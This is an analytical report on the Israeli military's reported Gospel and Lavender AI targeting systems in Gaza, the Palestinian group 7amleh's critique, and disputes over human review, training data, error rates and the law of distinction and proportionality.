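# Nadim Nashif and 7amleh on Israel's Gospel and Lavender targeting systems

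## The reported systems and the Palestinian group that responded

The Gospel and Lavender are computer systems that the Israeli military has reportedly used to select targets in the Gaza Strip. The Gospel, *Habsora* in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures for attack. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to be militants. Most of what is publicly known about how the systems work comes from two investigations by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published on 30 November 2023 and 3 April 2024.

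Both investigations appeared during the war that followed 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel's bombardment of Gaza has since killed around 73,500 Palestinians, according to health ministry figures in Al-Monitor's *In their words* (2026). Hamas runs the ministry, and the United Nations considers its figures reliable.

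7amleh (Arabic for "campaign"), in full The Arab Center for the Advancement of Social Media, is one of the Palestinian organisations that have criticised the Israeli military's use of AI, and Nadim Nashif is its director. Its main text on the subject is *Impacts of AI Technologies on Palestinian Lives and Narratives* (2024), a position paper by the writer and artist Ameera Kawash. Searches in English found no statement by Nashif about the Gospel or Lavender, though he may have made one in Arabic or Hebrew. This report therefore attributes the criticisms to 7amleh and the people who wrote for it.

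### 7amleh before the war

7amleh's stated purpose is to protect Palestinians' human and digital rights. Much of its work has concerned social media. It has documented the removal of Palestinian posts and accused Meta of moderating Arabic content too heavily and Hebrew content too little. The group was also concerned about surveillance early on, which led it to the subject of military technology before the war began.

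In late May 2023, six months before Abraham's first investigation, 7amleh hosted that year's Palestine Digital Activism Forum, which drew more than 1,500 participants. According to Human Rights Watch's *Palestinian Forum Highlights Threats of Autonomous Weapons*, Mona Shtaya of 7amleh argued on a panel about the militarisation of digital spaces that Israel tests surveillance tactics and software on Palestinians and later exports them. Her co-panelist from Human Rights Watch warned about autonomous weapons and called for a treaty to restrict them, pointing to remote-controlled gun turrets in Hebron and Bethlehem.

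### The Gospel

For the November 2023 investigation, Abraham spoke to seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, including military intelligence and air force personnel. He also used Palestinian testimony, data from Gaza and official Israeli statements. The military had already acknowledged the Gospel by name. On 2 November its spokesperson said the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace".

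According to the intelligence officers cited in +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, the Gospel processes more data than tens of thousands of officers could and, in real time, recommends sites to bomb. These include the private homes of people the army suspects of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Senior Hamas officials tend to go into tunnels when fighting starts, so in practice the system made the homes of junior members easy to find. A person looks over each target before an attack.

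The same investigation sorts the targets that Israeli aircraft struck into four kinds: ordinary military targets, tunnels, family homes, and "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings that the army attacks to pressure civilians. Human Rights Watch (2024), in a technical and legal assessment of the military's digital tools, attributes all four kinds to the Gospel. Abraham's sources made a narrower claim, linking the system by name to the homes, "among other things".

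Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that during the May 2021 operation in Gaza an AI-based "machine" generated 100 new targets a day, whereas in the past the army had sometimes created 50 in a year. The machine belonged to the Targets Administrative Division, a unit of several hundred people that the army set up in 2019. One of its members told Abraham that the staff worked through a checklist and that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.

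For the war that began in October 2023, the military's own figure was 12,000 targets in the first 27 days. By 10 November it had counted 15,000 struck in 35 days. The totals that +972 Magazine gives for earlier operations allow a comparison:

| Operation in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead, 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | about 155 |
| Pillar of Defense, 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | about 190 |
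| Protective Edge, 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| Guardian of the Walls, 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | about 136 |
| War from October 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | about 430 |

Officers who had served in 2014 and 2021 said that, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had then run out of targets of military value. Abraham suggested that the Gospel was why this had not happened again, which is plausible but an inference. He also reported that the army had become willing to bomb a wider range of targets, and that it classed 1,329 of the 2,687 it struck in the first five days as power targets. A looser definition of a target lengthens the list with or without AI, and the military has not published how many of the 15,000 targets began as Gospel recommendations.

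### Lavender and Where's Daddy?

The second investigation, Abraham's (2024) *'Lavender'*, concerned the targeting of people. It relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the current war and worked first-hand with AI-generated targets. They said the army changed its policy before it changed its tools. In earlier wars the army had reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it might kill at home even with civilians nearby. Officers manually cross-checked the evidence of each man's rank, found his address and established when he was there. After 7 October the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. The number of human targets grew from a few dozen to tens of thousands, too many to research individually.

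Lavender's developers trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The software picks up characteristics, or "features", that recur among them and looks for the same ones in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Human Rights Watch says the technique is probably positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier learns from confirmed examples of both militants and civilians, but this method has confirmed examples only of militants. Everyone else is unlabelled, and the algorithm estimates which of them are militants by how closely they resemble the known cases.

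Lavender gives almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. A high score means that someone shares several features with the people in the training data. Officers, not the software, set the cut-off for the target list, and they changed it. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. The often-quoted figure of 37,000 people, about 1.6% of the population, was the list's peak, and B. said the number changed all the time with "where you set the bar". The military denies that a kill list exists.

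At first, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. A person still had to approve each target. The sources said this took seconds, but the military says an analyst examines every target independently.

The army then had to find the person. Its surveillance systems could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a family house. Officers entered the approved names into Where's Daddy? and other tracking programs, which followed thousands of people at once. When a tracked person came home, the program alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

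Before a strike, officers compared the number of civilians they expected to kill with the limit then in force, and chose a weapon. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior operatives, to save the more expensive guided ones. It therefore did not bomb junior operatives who lived in high-rises. When they lived in buildings of a few floors, the bomb usually collapsed the whole building on the people inside.

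The officers' accounts do not fully agree on timing. One of them, E., said the army bombed junior militants en masse for at most the first two weeks of the war, and stopped mainly to save munitions. But the army reportedly gave blanket approval for Lavender's lists about two weeks in, and another source said the tracking programs did not cover everyone Lavender had marked until some weeks later, when ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. is right, far fewer strikes can have resulted from Lavender scores than if the practice continued into November. The sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets in this way.

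### What outsiders could check

All of these officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024), which summarised the Lavender investigation the day after it appeared, said it could not verify their accounts. Other evidence supports parts of the story, most strongly the early stages. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, described a system that learns from known militants and rates other people by similarity. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the system was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, had proposed a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book published under a pen name. The military itself describes Lavender as a database.

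There is less evidence for the later stages. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but it could not confirm any other technical details. It also could not document when and where the army had used any of these systems, or what other information officers had consulted alongside them. The accounts of how brief the human check was, how bombs were chosen and how a score led to the destruction of a particular house all rest on what the officers told Abraham.

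More testimony came in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor presented *NAZA*, a documentary in which 24 Israeli military or intelligence figures speak on camera with their identities protected. They describe how the army combined mass surveillance of Gaza with AI to identify people for assassination, as Al-Monitor reported from the Venice Film Festival. This group is much larger than the original six but not fully independent of them, since the same journalist found the witnesses and viewers cannot tell whether any of the earlier sources are among them. Days later the Israeli army chief ordered an investigation into the film, according to Middle East Monitor's *Israeli army chief orders investigation into documentary revealing AI-assisted Gaza strikes* (2026).

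### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Lawyers and arms-control specialists distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, using what its sensors detect. A decision-support system is software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally makes the decision. Press coverage has sometimes treated Gospel and Lavender as machines that kill on their own.

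According to the reported facts, the Gospel and Lavender are both decision-support systems. The Gospel recommends buildings to bomb, and Lavender produces a score. Neither releases a weapon, and a person has to approve the target and order the strike. Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned for a treaty against autonomous weapons, accepts that these tools are not such weapons and calls them data processing systems. Andersin (2025), in *The use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the law of targeting*, also treats Lavender as an AI decision-support system.

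The classification depends on who makes the decision, however little thought that person gives it. A treaty that banned only autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch defines them, would not prohibit either system, so a critic of Lavender would have to rely on the existing law of war or on rules for how armies use such software.

### The February 2024 paper

7amleh published its position paper on 22 February 2024. In its announcement, 7amleh (2024) names Kawash as the author, in collaboration with the organisation. In *What does decolonising AI really mean?*, Della Ratta (2025) introduces her as a Palestinian-Iraqi-American artist and researcher. The paper discusses the Gospel in a few paragraphs of a section on automated warfare. Most of the paper concerns other uses of AI, including image generators that depict Palestinian children holding guns, automated moderation on social media, and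 facial recognition in Hebron and East Jerusalem.

Kawash worked from published reports, books and news articles. For the Gospel she cites Abraham's November investigation and a December 2023 report by the American broadcaster NPR, so her paper makes an argument about the system but adds no new evidence of how it works. She had written for +972 in May 2023 about Amnesty International's research on facial recognition.

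Her section does not distinguish decision support from autonomous weapons. It discusses the Gospel alongside the Smart Shooter, a gun system in Hebron that she describes as an autonomous weapon but Human Rights Watch lists among remote-controlled turrets. Some of what she writes about machines replacing human decisions is therefore about the gun, and applies to the Gospel only if the officers who approved its targets did so without real review. The paper does not mention Lavender, because Abraham made it public six weeks later.

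## Whether automation weakens human responsibility

### The argument in the 7amleh paper

One of Kawash's main concerns about military AI is who answers for an attack. Across several paragraphs, she argues that machine learning lets an army carry out more attacks more quickly, that software supplements or replaces human decisions, and that the burden of responsibility moves from people to machines. She only implies that the first two changes cause the third, since she lists the growth in attacks and the shift of responsibility side by side as ethical concerns. The argument is hers and 7amleh's, and Nashif is not known to have made it himself.

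In her glossary she also writes that many AI systems are "black boxes", meaning that people cannot see clearly how they reach a result, and warns that decisions made this way may erode human accountability. For example, an officer who does not know why the software recommended a house as a target cannot fully explain his decision to bomb it.

The claim about replacing human decisions comes from her paragraph on the Smart Shooter, the gun in Hebron that she describes as firing stun grenades to disperse crowds. The claim applies less strongly to the Gospel in Gaza. A person has to approve the Gospel's recommendations, so the software replaces human decisions only to the extent that reviewers do not really examine what it recommends.

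"Responsibility" can also mean either being answerable for a strike or thinking it through before approving it. A commander can remain answerable even if the officer who approved the strike gave it no real thought. Kawash's wording covers both meanings, and the evidence about each is different.

Even defenders of the army accept the claim about speed. Tal Mimran, an Israeli law professor, and three colleagues wrote *Beyond the Headlines* (2024) to correct the press coverage. The Lieber Institute published the commentary on the website of West Point, the US military academy, about three weeks before Kawash's paper appeared. They wrote that an AI tool the army had already used in 2021 had produced 200 possible targets in the current war, and that it did in seconds what once took many analysts several weeks.

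### What the military denies

*Expedient or Reckless?*, by the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott, quotes the military's response to the Lavender investigation, given in a statement to The Guardian. The military said Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, which gives analysts up-to-date information on members of armed groups. It added, "This is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack." The military also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people.

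The statement denies that a name in Lavender is enough to justify an attack, but not that the software picks out people as possible militants. A database can do that too, and the Unit 8200 officer who lectured in Tel Aviv in 2023 had described ranking people and setting a threshold. The word "confirmed" is also less reassuring if reviewers confirm nearly every name they see, because a list of unconfirmed suspects then works in practice as a target list.

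The military also replies that people make the decisions, with an analyst examining each target independently and a commander authorising the strike. It has described the goal for the Gospel as a "complete match" between the software's recommendation and an analyst's, according to *Israel’s Targeting AI*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. A match is good evidence for the recommendation if the analyst reaches a conclusion before seeing it, but an analyst who sees it first may only have gone along with it.

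Abraham's sources agree that a person approved each target. Their disagreement with the military is about how much that approval involved.

### Twenty seconds

The sources said that officers typically spent about 20 seconds on a Lavender target before approving it. Elliott notes that the military does not explicitly deny this. At that rate, one officer could review 37,000 names, the list's reported peak, in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the officer spent an hour researching each name, the list would take almost 18 years of full-time work.

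What the officers checked matters more than how long they took. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said they had to establish only that the target was male. He said this and the limit on civilian deaths were the only supervision for many months. That is hard to reconcile with the account of the officer called E., who says the army bombed junior militants en masse for two weeks.

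Checking that a target is a man can expose some mix-ups, but it cannot show whether he is a militant. If Abraham's description is right, then once officers had set the threshold, nobody judged whether each man was a militant, which was the question Lavender was supposed to help with. Kawash's word "replaced" is fair for that step, even though she was writing about another system.

The usual explanation for reviews like these is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. In the Lieber Institute commentary, Mimran and his colleagues concede that this bias is hard to avoid, especially in intense fighting, and say armies should account for it when training troops to use such tools. They still maintain that commanders are free to disregard the Gospel and must authorise every target.

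Automation bias may not be the best explanation here, though, because it is a mistake made by someone who is supposed to check the software's output. According to Abraham's sources, the army allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists wholesale after checking a sample. An officer working under that rule might distrust the software and approve the name anyway. Training can reduce automation bias, but a commander would have to change the rule.

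It would help to know how often officers rejected the software's recommendations. Mimran has said that lawyers and commanders sometimes send machine-proposed targets back. But as of 7 December 2026, the military had not disclosed how often officers overrode the tools, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026). Even a low rate would be ambiguous, because officers would seldom need to overrule an accurate system.

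### Lawyers and later checks

Mimran and Dahan, one of his co-authors, answer the point about the 20 seconds more directly. According to Elliott, they say tools such as Lavender and the Gospel play only "a very preliminary" part in targeting. They say the recommendations then go to a "target room", where legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers analyse them more carefully. If so, a hasty first check would matter much less, because someone else would catch the errors.

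Elliott doubts that the later checks could keep up. The air force said it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour. Mimran had estimated that at most about 50 lawyers advised the command responsible for Gaza. Allowing for shifts and other duties, Elliott assumes that perhaps ten were working at any one time on targets, and he finds it implausible that so few could have reviewed the targets diligently.

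Elliott's figures are less damning than he suggests. If ten lawyers, a number he guessed, shared 36 targets an hour, they would have almost 17 minutes for each. The army's count of 2,687 targets in the first five days, which Abraham reported, would give them about 27 minutes. Either is a short time to decide whether to bomb a home, but it is far longer than 20 seconds, and the army had probably validated some of the targets before the war.

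He has a stronger case with Fire Factory, a third Israeli system. It calculates how much ammunition a strike needs, proposes a schedule, and assigns and prioritises targets. Mimran and his colleagues say it combines target development with the next phase, in which an army works out how to attack. Elliott, who has served in the Australian infantry, calls this a red flag, because intelligence staff should decide what counts as a target without pressure from the people who will strike it.

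A former military lawyer named Cox disputed much of this in a comment below the article. In his experience, intelligence and operations staff work closely together, and separating them would put more civilians at risk. He called legal review of every target good practice, but wrote that an army in large-scale combat cannot always manage it. He also criticised Elliott for relying on unnamed sources. Cox's point about legal review weakens Elliott's inference, but also the assurance that a careful legal check always follows the software's recommendation.

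Elliott hypothesizes that both sides may be telling the truth. Mimran and Dahan describe what the tools are for and how the process is supposed to work, while Abraham's sources describe what officers did with the tools in the first weeks of the war. This would explain how the military can describe its procedures accurately without answering the officers, but it depends on the officers' accounts being reliable.

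### A sceptic revises his view

Noah Sylvia, a military technology researcher at RUSI, initially doubted press claims about what the Gospel could do. Creating a target means weighing many kinds of data for relevance and reliability, and software that did this alone would be far ahead of anything other armies had deployed. In his first RUSI commentary, he thought it much more likely that the software found patterns in the intelligence and people created the targets. Commanders would want several human sources to cross-check a recommendation, which would use up some of the time the software saved. He also wrote that military lawyers had to approve every target, even when there were hundreds in a day.

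About nine months into the war, Sylvia changed his mind on much of this. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, he wrote that the Lavender reports had challenged many assumptions. He now thought it unlikely that a lawyer had rigorously examined every strike. He attributed the hurried reviews to a probable mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and tiredness. He concluded that the army had used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than to refine it.

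Sylvia's second article does not independently confirm Abraham's reporting. Sylvia had no access to the systems and wrote that nobody could fully judge the claims without such access. Besides the published testimony, his main evidence was the number of targets, which he thought was too high for people to have created or thoroughly analysed every one.

Sylvia came to accept much of what Kawash feared about speed and cursory review, but he still rejected the idea that responsibility passes to the machine. In the first article he wrote that people had knowingly approved and ordered every strike, and in the second that any failures of accuracy or discrimination "must be blamed solely on human choices".

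### Decisions by commanders

Others objected that blaming machines could excuse commanders too easily. In *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, published in +972 three weeks after the Lavender investigation, Goodfriend (2024) wrote that foreign commentators had imagined weapons escaping their operators' control and killing at whim. Experts in international law and AI warfare told her that the carnage in Gaza resulted from concerted human decisions. On this view, Israel's military and political leaders are responsible, and the technology companies that supply them may be too.

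The reporting on Lavender supports her. People, not the software, chose to widen the category of human targets, to set and lower the threshold, and to let officers use the lists wholesale. The software made it possible to carry out these policies on a large scale.

This objection applies more to Kawash's conclusion than to her worry about lost judgement. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has little say in who dies. The people who designed his job have much more, and much of the responsibility he no longer exercises passes to them. Some of it stays with the fairly junior officers who chose whom to track.

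### NAZA and the military's response

*NAZA*, a 2026 documentary named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, supports Goodfriend's view more than Kawash's. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), say they interviewed 24 witnesses over three years, most of them intelligence officers. They describe it as a film about orders and policies, not deviations from them, and conclude that the army killed civilians intentionally.

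One officer said that in hundreds of cases he knew a family was going about its normal life, with a television on or a baby crying, before he cleared the strike. Asked why, he replied, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." By his own account, he knew what would happen and approved it, so he was not deferring to a machine, and a longer review would not necessarily have changed his decision.

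The directors also write that they had published some of the testimonies in earlier investigations. At least some of the 24 are therefore not new witnesses, and the film is not wholly separate evidence for the earlier reports. Some press coverage repeated the habit that Goodfriend had criticised. The headline of Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) ended with "AI Picks Who Dies".

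The Israeli military (IDF) first responded on 11 September with a categorical rejection, saying that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or even whether they had served. In a detailed rebuttal on 1 October, it denied letting AI select targets, as Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. It now objected that the film relied on uncorroborated testimony from junior intelligence personnel, according to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026). This objection differs from its earlier doubt about whether the witnesses had served at all.

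By December, when The Guardian put the film online, the argument had narrowed to what the witnesses could know. The military said they spoke mainly about early intelligence gathering and could offer little insight into approval, which involves legal advisers and specialists in limiting civilian harm. This is similar to Mimran and Dahan's point about the tools' preliminary role. According to i24NEWS, The Guardian replied that some witnesses had taken part in several stages, including final approval, and that it had checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources.

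If The Guardian is right, the military's main objection fails for those witnesses, but readers cannot check this because their identities are secret. The military's statement that AI tools have never selected targets "autonomously" does not settle the matter, since Abraham's sources had always said that a person approved each target.

### Thousands of separate decisions

Sebastian Ben Daniel, a writer for +972, wrote about blame twice that autumn. *Why ‘NAZA’ terrifies Israel's liberal elite* (Ben Daniel, 2026) names the army's most prestigious and highly educated soldiers as the primary culprits. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), published on 30 November, discusses what the software contributed.

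Ben Daniel begins with an exchange reported by the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then the military's chief of staff, told ministers the military had hit 1,500 targets from the air. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. Ben Daniel argues that AI closed the gap between what the government wanted and what the army's procedures could supply.

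Nashif sees human approval of strikes as part of the problem. The law of war applies to attacks one at a time. Under the rule of proportionality, for example, a commander weighs the civilian harm he expects from a strike against its expected military advantage. An army that produces targets by the thousand can approve each strike separately without anyone having to justify the total. Mass bombing then looks like thousands of legally defensible decisions, and the officers can think of themselves as technicians.

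Kawash touched on this in February 2024, when she cited critics who said the Gospel served to maximise destruction while providing a technological pretext for it. Ben Daniel goes further by explaining how the pretext might work even if a person approves every target, so proof that officers always signed off would answer Kawash's fear that machines replace people but not his argument.

His claim that the killing could not have happened on this scale without AI is harder to establish. The cabinet exchange shows that the army wanted approved targets before it bombed, which supports his point about legal appearances. But it also shows that the prime minister was prepared to bomb without them. Without the software, the army might have run short of targets, as it did in 2014, or loosened its rules further.

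## Data, mistaken identity and civilian deaths

### The paper's claims about data

Kawash also doubts that software like the Gospel can tell civilians from fighters. She writes that the system uses an Israeli military database of suspected fighters, and that experts believe the database draws on drone footage, phone communications and surveillance cameras. She does not name the experts or cite them separately. Her paragraph ends with a footnote to +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, in which a former intelligence officer described a "mass assassination factory".

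She also repeats the critics' charge of a technological pretext in reply to Israel's claim that the system reduces civilian casualties, citing Brumfiel's NPR report, *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Her doubt about telling civilians from fighters has no footnote, so it is best read as her own and 7amleh's. Nashif is not known to have commented on the data behind either system.

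The military's account fits much of what she says about data sources. An IDF (2024) explainer, last updated on 19 October 2026, lists satellite and aerial imagery, intercepted communications, ground sensors, human sources, enemy documents and open sources as possible intelligence on targets. According to the explainer, the Gospel combines large amounts of data from separate datasets and suggests which objects an analyst should examine. +972 Magazine reported in 2025 that the army had stored millions of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers. None of this establishes which data the Gospel uses. A database of people is a surprising input for software that recommends buildings, unless the Gospel uses it to find suspected militants' homes.

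The evidence about cameras is mostly indirect. Andersin cites a March 2024 New York Times report in which an Israeli official said that a facial recognition programme in Gaza had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. She thinks face matches may feed into Lavender, but this is unconfirmed. Even a correct match only identifies a person, so an analyst would still have to find out whether he is a fighter.

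Kawash's doubt about accuracy was general. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, had similarly warned NPR that AI algorithms are "notoriously flawed with high error rates", according to a summary by OODA Loop (2023). Neither she nor Kawash had an error rate for the Gospel. More specific evidence came later, mostly about Lavender.

### What Lavender learned from

In September 2024 Human Rights Watch concluded that four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy?, relied on faulty data and rough approximations. The organization had no access to the software and worked from officials' statements, press reports, interviews, and data that the military had posted online, apparently by mistake.

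Human Rights Watch mainly criticises Lavender for classing people as militants because they resemble known ones. The training method has confirmed examples only of militants, so Human Rights Watch says the results rest largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". The algorithm can learn to treat harmless behaviour as suspicious, even though the law of war requires a presumption that a person is a civilian. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably uses the same method, but says less is known about that system.

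An army can test this method by checking a sample of the results, so "guesswork" is a harsh word for it. The examples the software learned from may be a worse problem. Someone who had worked with Lavender's data science team told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Lavender would then learn to associate their communication patterns with militancy, and would be more likely to mark other civilians who communicated in similar ways. An officer who saw only the score could not detect that the training data had influenced it in this way.

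Andersin cites a 2021 assessment by the Gaza Conflict Task Force that found the army lacked data to teach its algorithms what was not a target. She also says that Lavender's training data included militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name. Abraham's sources instead described these people as civilians whom Lavender sometimes flagged by mistake.

According to B., the senior officer, most of Lavender's mistakes involved phones. A Hamas member might give his phone to his son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army would then bomb that person at home. Human Rights Watch warns that a phone is a poor stand-in for a person in wartime, when people often change numbers and devices. It adds that the usual methods of locating phones are not accurate enough on their own for a precision attack.

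### The WhatsApp allegation

The Lavender investigation does not say that the system marked people for being in a WhatsApp group with a militant, though that claim spread in spring 2024. It mentions WhatsApp when describing a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel of Unit 8200. The book gives examples of features that could raise a person's rating, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, but it does not name Lavender. Human Rights Watch says that the book may offer some insight into Lavender, but that nobody can fully know what data the system uses without access to it.

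The software engineer Paul Biggar nevertheless described shared WhatsApp groups as a major factor in Lavender's selections, and accused Meta, which owns WhatsApp, of complicity. In May 2024 Sada Social, another Palestinian digital rights organisation, called for an investigation of Meta. In response to the allegation, Meta said that WhatsApp has no backdoors and does not give governments information in bulk.

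7amleh is not known to have taken a position on this. Kawash's paper came out before the allegation and discusses WhatsApp in connection with AI-generated stickers.

Meta's denial could be true even if Lavender uses group membership. Encryption hides what people write, but someone monitoring network traffic may still work out who is in contact with whom. An internal WhatsApp threat assessment from March 2024 described attacks of this kind, which require all members of a group to be on the same network. A seized phone can also reveal its owner's groups. Sariel's book is good evidence that a senior intelligence officer considered this information useful, but not that Lavender uses it or that Meta supplied it.

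### One in ten

Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. If the other 10% were wrong, and the same rate applied to all 37,000 people on the list at its peak, Lavender had wrongly marked 3,700 people.

This rate is the share of marked people who should not have been on the list. Those 3,700 people are about 0.16% of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, so Lavender could classify almost every civilian correctly and still be wrong about one in ten of the people it marked.

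The size of the sample is not public. If it was 400, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, which means roughly 2,600 to 4,800 people were wrongly listed. But the sample may not have represented the list at its peak, because officers kept changing the cut-off. Lowering it adds people who look less like known militants, and Lavender is probably wrong about more of them. In an invented example, a strict cut-off gives 20,000 names, of which 10% are wrong, and a lower one adds 17,000, of which 30% are wrong. The full list then contains 7,100 mistakes, or 19%. A sound check of an early list could therefore understate the error rate in a later one.

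The definition of a Hamas operative matters just as much. Hamas ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so a police officer could be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. Abraham describes the check as a test of affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere says the 10% were people outside the military wing. If the checkers counted police officers as correct results, more than 10% of those marked were not fighters. B. said that when the army defined an operative more broadly, Lavender started marking police officers and civil defence staff. A looser definition can lower the measured error rate while putting more civilians on the list.

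The 3,700 people were marked but not necessarily killed. Andersin writes that they "were unlawfully targeted", on the stated assumption that the army attacked everyone on the list, which it probably did not. In 2025, +972 Magazine reported on a classified army database showing that, as of May that year, Israel believed it had killed about 8,900 militants. The database may omit some junior militants whose deaths nobody confirmed, but 8,900 is still far below the 37,000 people on the list.

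### Distinction and the duty to check

Under the rule of distinction, an army may attack combatants and military objectives but must not direct attacks at civilians. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the rule, which is also part of customary international law. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The military also regards members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, as lawful targets. Working for a Hamas-run ministry does not by itself put someone in either category.

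Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify a target. Whether a mistaken killing is unlawful therefore depends largely on how carefully the attacker checked, so Andersin goes too far in calling all 3,700 cases unlawful. Her argument about verification is stronger. She writes that Lavender finds correlations, whereas deciding whether someone is taking part in hostilities requires judging what he is doing and in what circumstances. A commander who cannot see why the software chose a man will struggle to make that judgement.

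Andersin does not conclude that the law forbids such systems. She even suggests that an army with facial recognition might have to use it where it helps verify a target's identity. But she wants commanders to slow down and says restricting these tools may be necessary where many civilians are present.

Some of Abraham's sources defended the statistical approach. One said that officers did not need to know the machine was right in a particular case, because "statistically it's fine". B. trusted the machine more than he would a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The argument is serious because people make mistakes too, and the army has not published an error rate for its older, manual method. However, the duty to verify applies to each target. If officers know that about one target in ten is not a militant, and a feasible check would identify some of those men, they still have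 to make that check even if the system is accurate on average.

According to Human Rights Watch, if Israeli forces acted on these tools' recommendations without sufficient scrutiny or other information, as the press has reported, and the resulting attacks harmed civilians, those attacks would violate the laws of war and could be war crimes.

According to the IDF explainer, the military's rules forbid identifying someone as a target solely because he is listed in Lavender. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that some units had treated anyone listed in Lavender as a confirmed militant. The IDF (2025) replied that it was unaware of such cases, that they would breach its protocols, and that only three of more than 100 interviewees had made the claim. The testimony of those three supports Abraham's sources about practice in some units, but does not show that the whole army worked this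 way.

### The civilians around a target

Even if the army had identified every target correctly, most of the deaths that Abraham's sources described would still have happened. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack only if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, so an attack that an army knows will kill civilians is not necessarily illegal.

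Two sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant whom Lavender had marked. It had previously allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants. B. remembered a limit of 15 in the first week, though he said officers hardly counted the people in a house. The limit then fell to five, which made attacks difficult when a whole family was at home, and later rose again. Sources said the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders.

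Abraham quotes Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, as saying that the limit on civilian deaths when targeting a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The Israeli military rejects such comparisons because Hamas had embedded itself so deeply among civilians. That may explain why more civilians were at risk, but it doesn't explain how many civilian deaths the military accepted to kill a junior militant.

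A source called A. gave the example of a house containing one Hamas operative and ten civilians. If the army bombed 100 such houses, and Lavender was wrong about ten of the men, the strikes would kill 1,010 civilians, including the ten misidentified men and the 1,000 other people in the houses. Perfect identification would spare 110 of them, but the other 900 would still die because the army had accepted their deaths in advance. This hypothetical example suggests that Kawash's worry about distinction covers only a small part of the harm.

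Andersin argues that a preset number of deaths cannot determine whether an attack is proportionate. The number accounts for the expected harm but not the military advantage, which may be much greater when the target is a senior commander than when it is a junior fighter. There is also no agreed scale for comparing the two. Andersin cites a 2020 study in which legal and military experts could not agree on the maximum acceptable number of civilian deaths.

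### The military's answer on proportionality

In its full reply to The Guardian, the IDF said it assesses the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. In a January 2025 statement, it denied giving commanders sweeping authority to endanger up to 20 civilians per strike. It said thresholds for expected civilian harm determine which level of command must approve an attack, and that every commander must still assess each strike individually.

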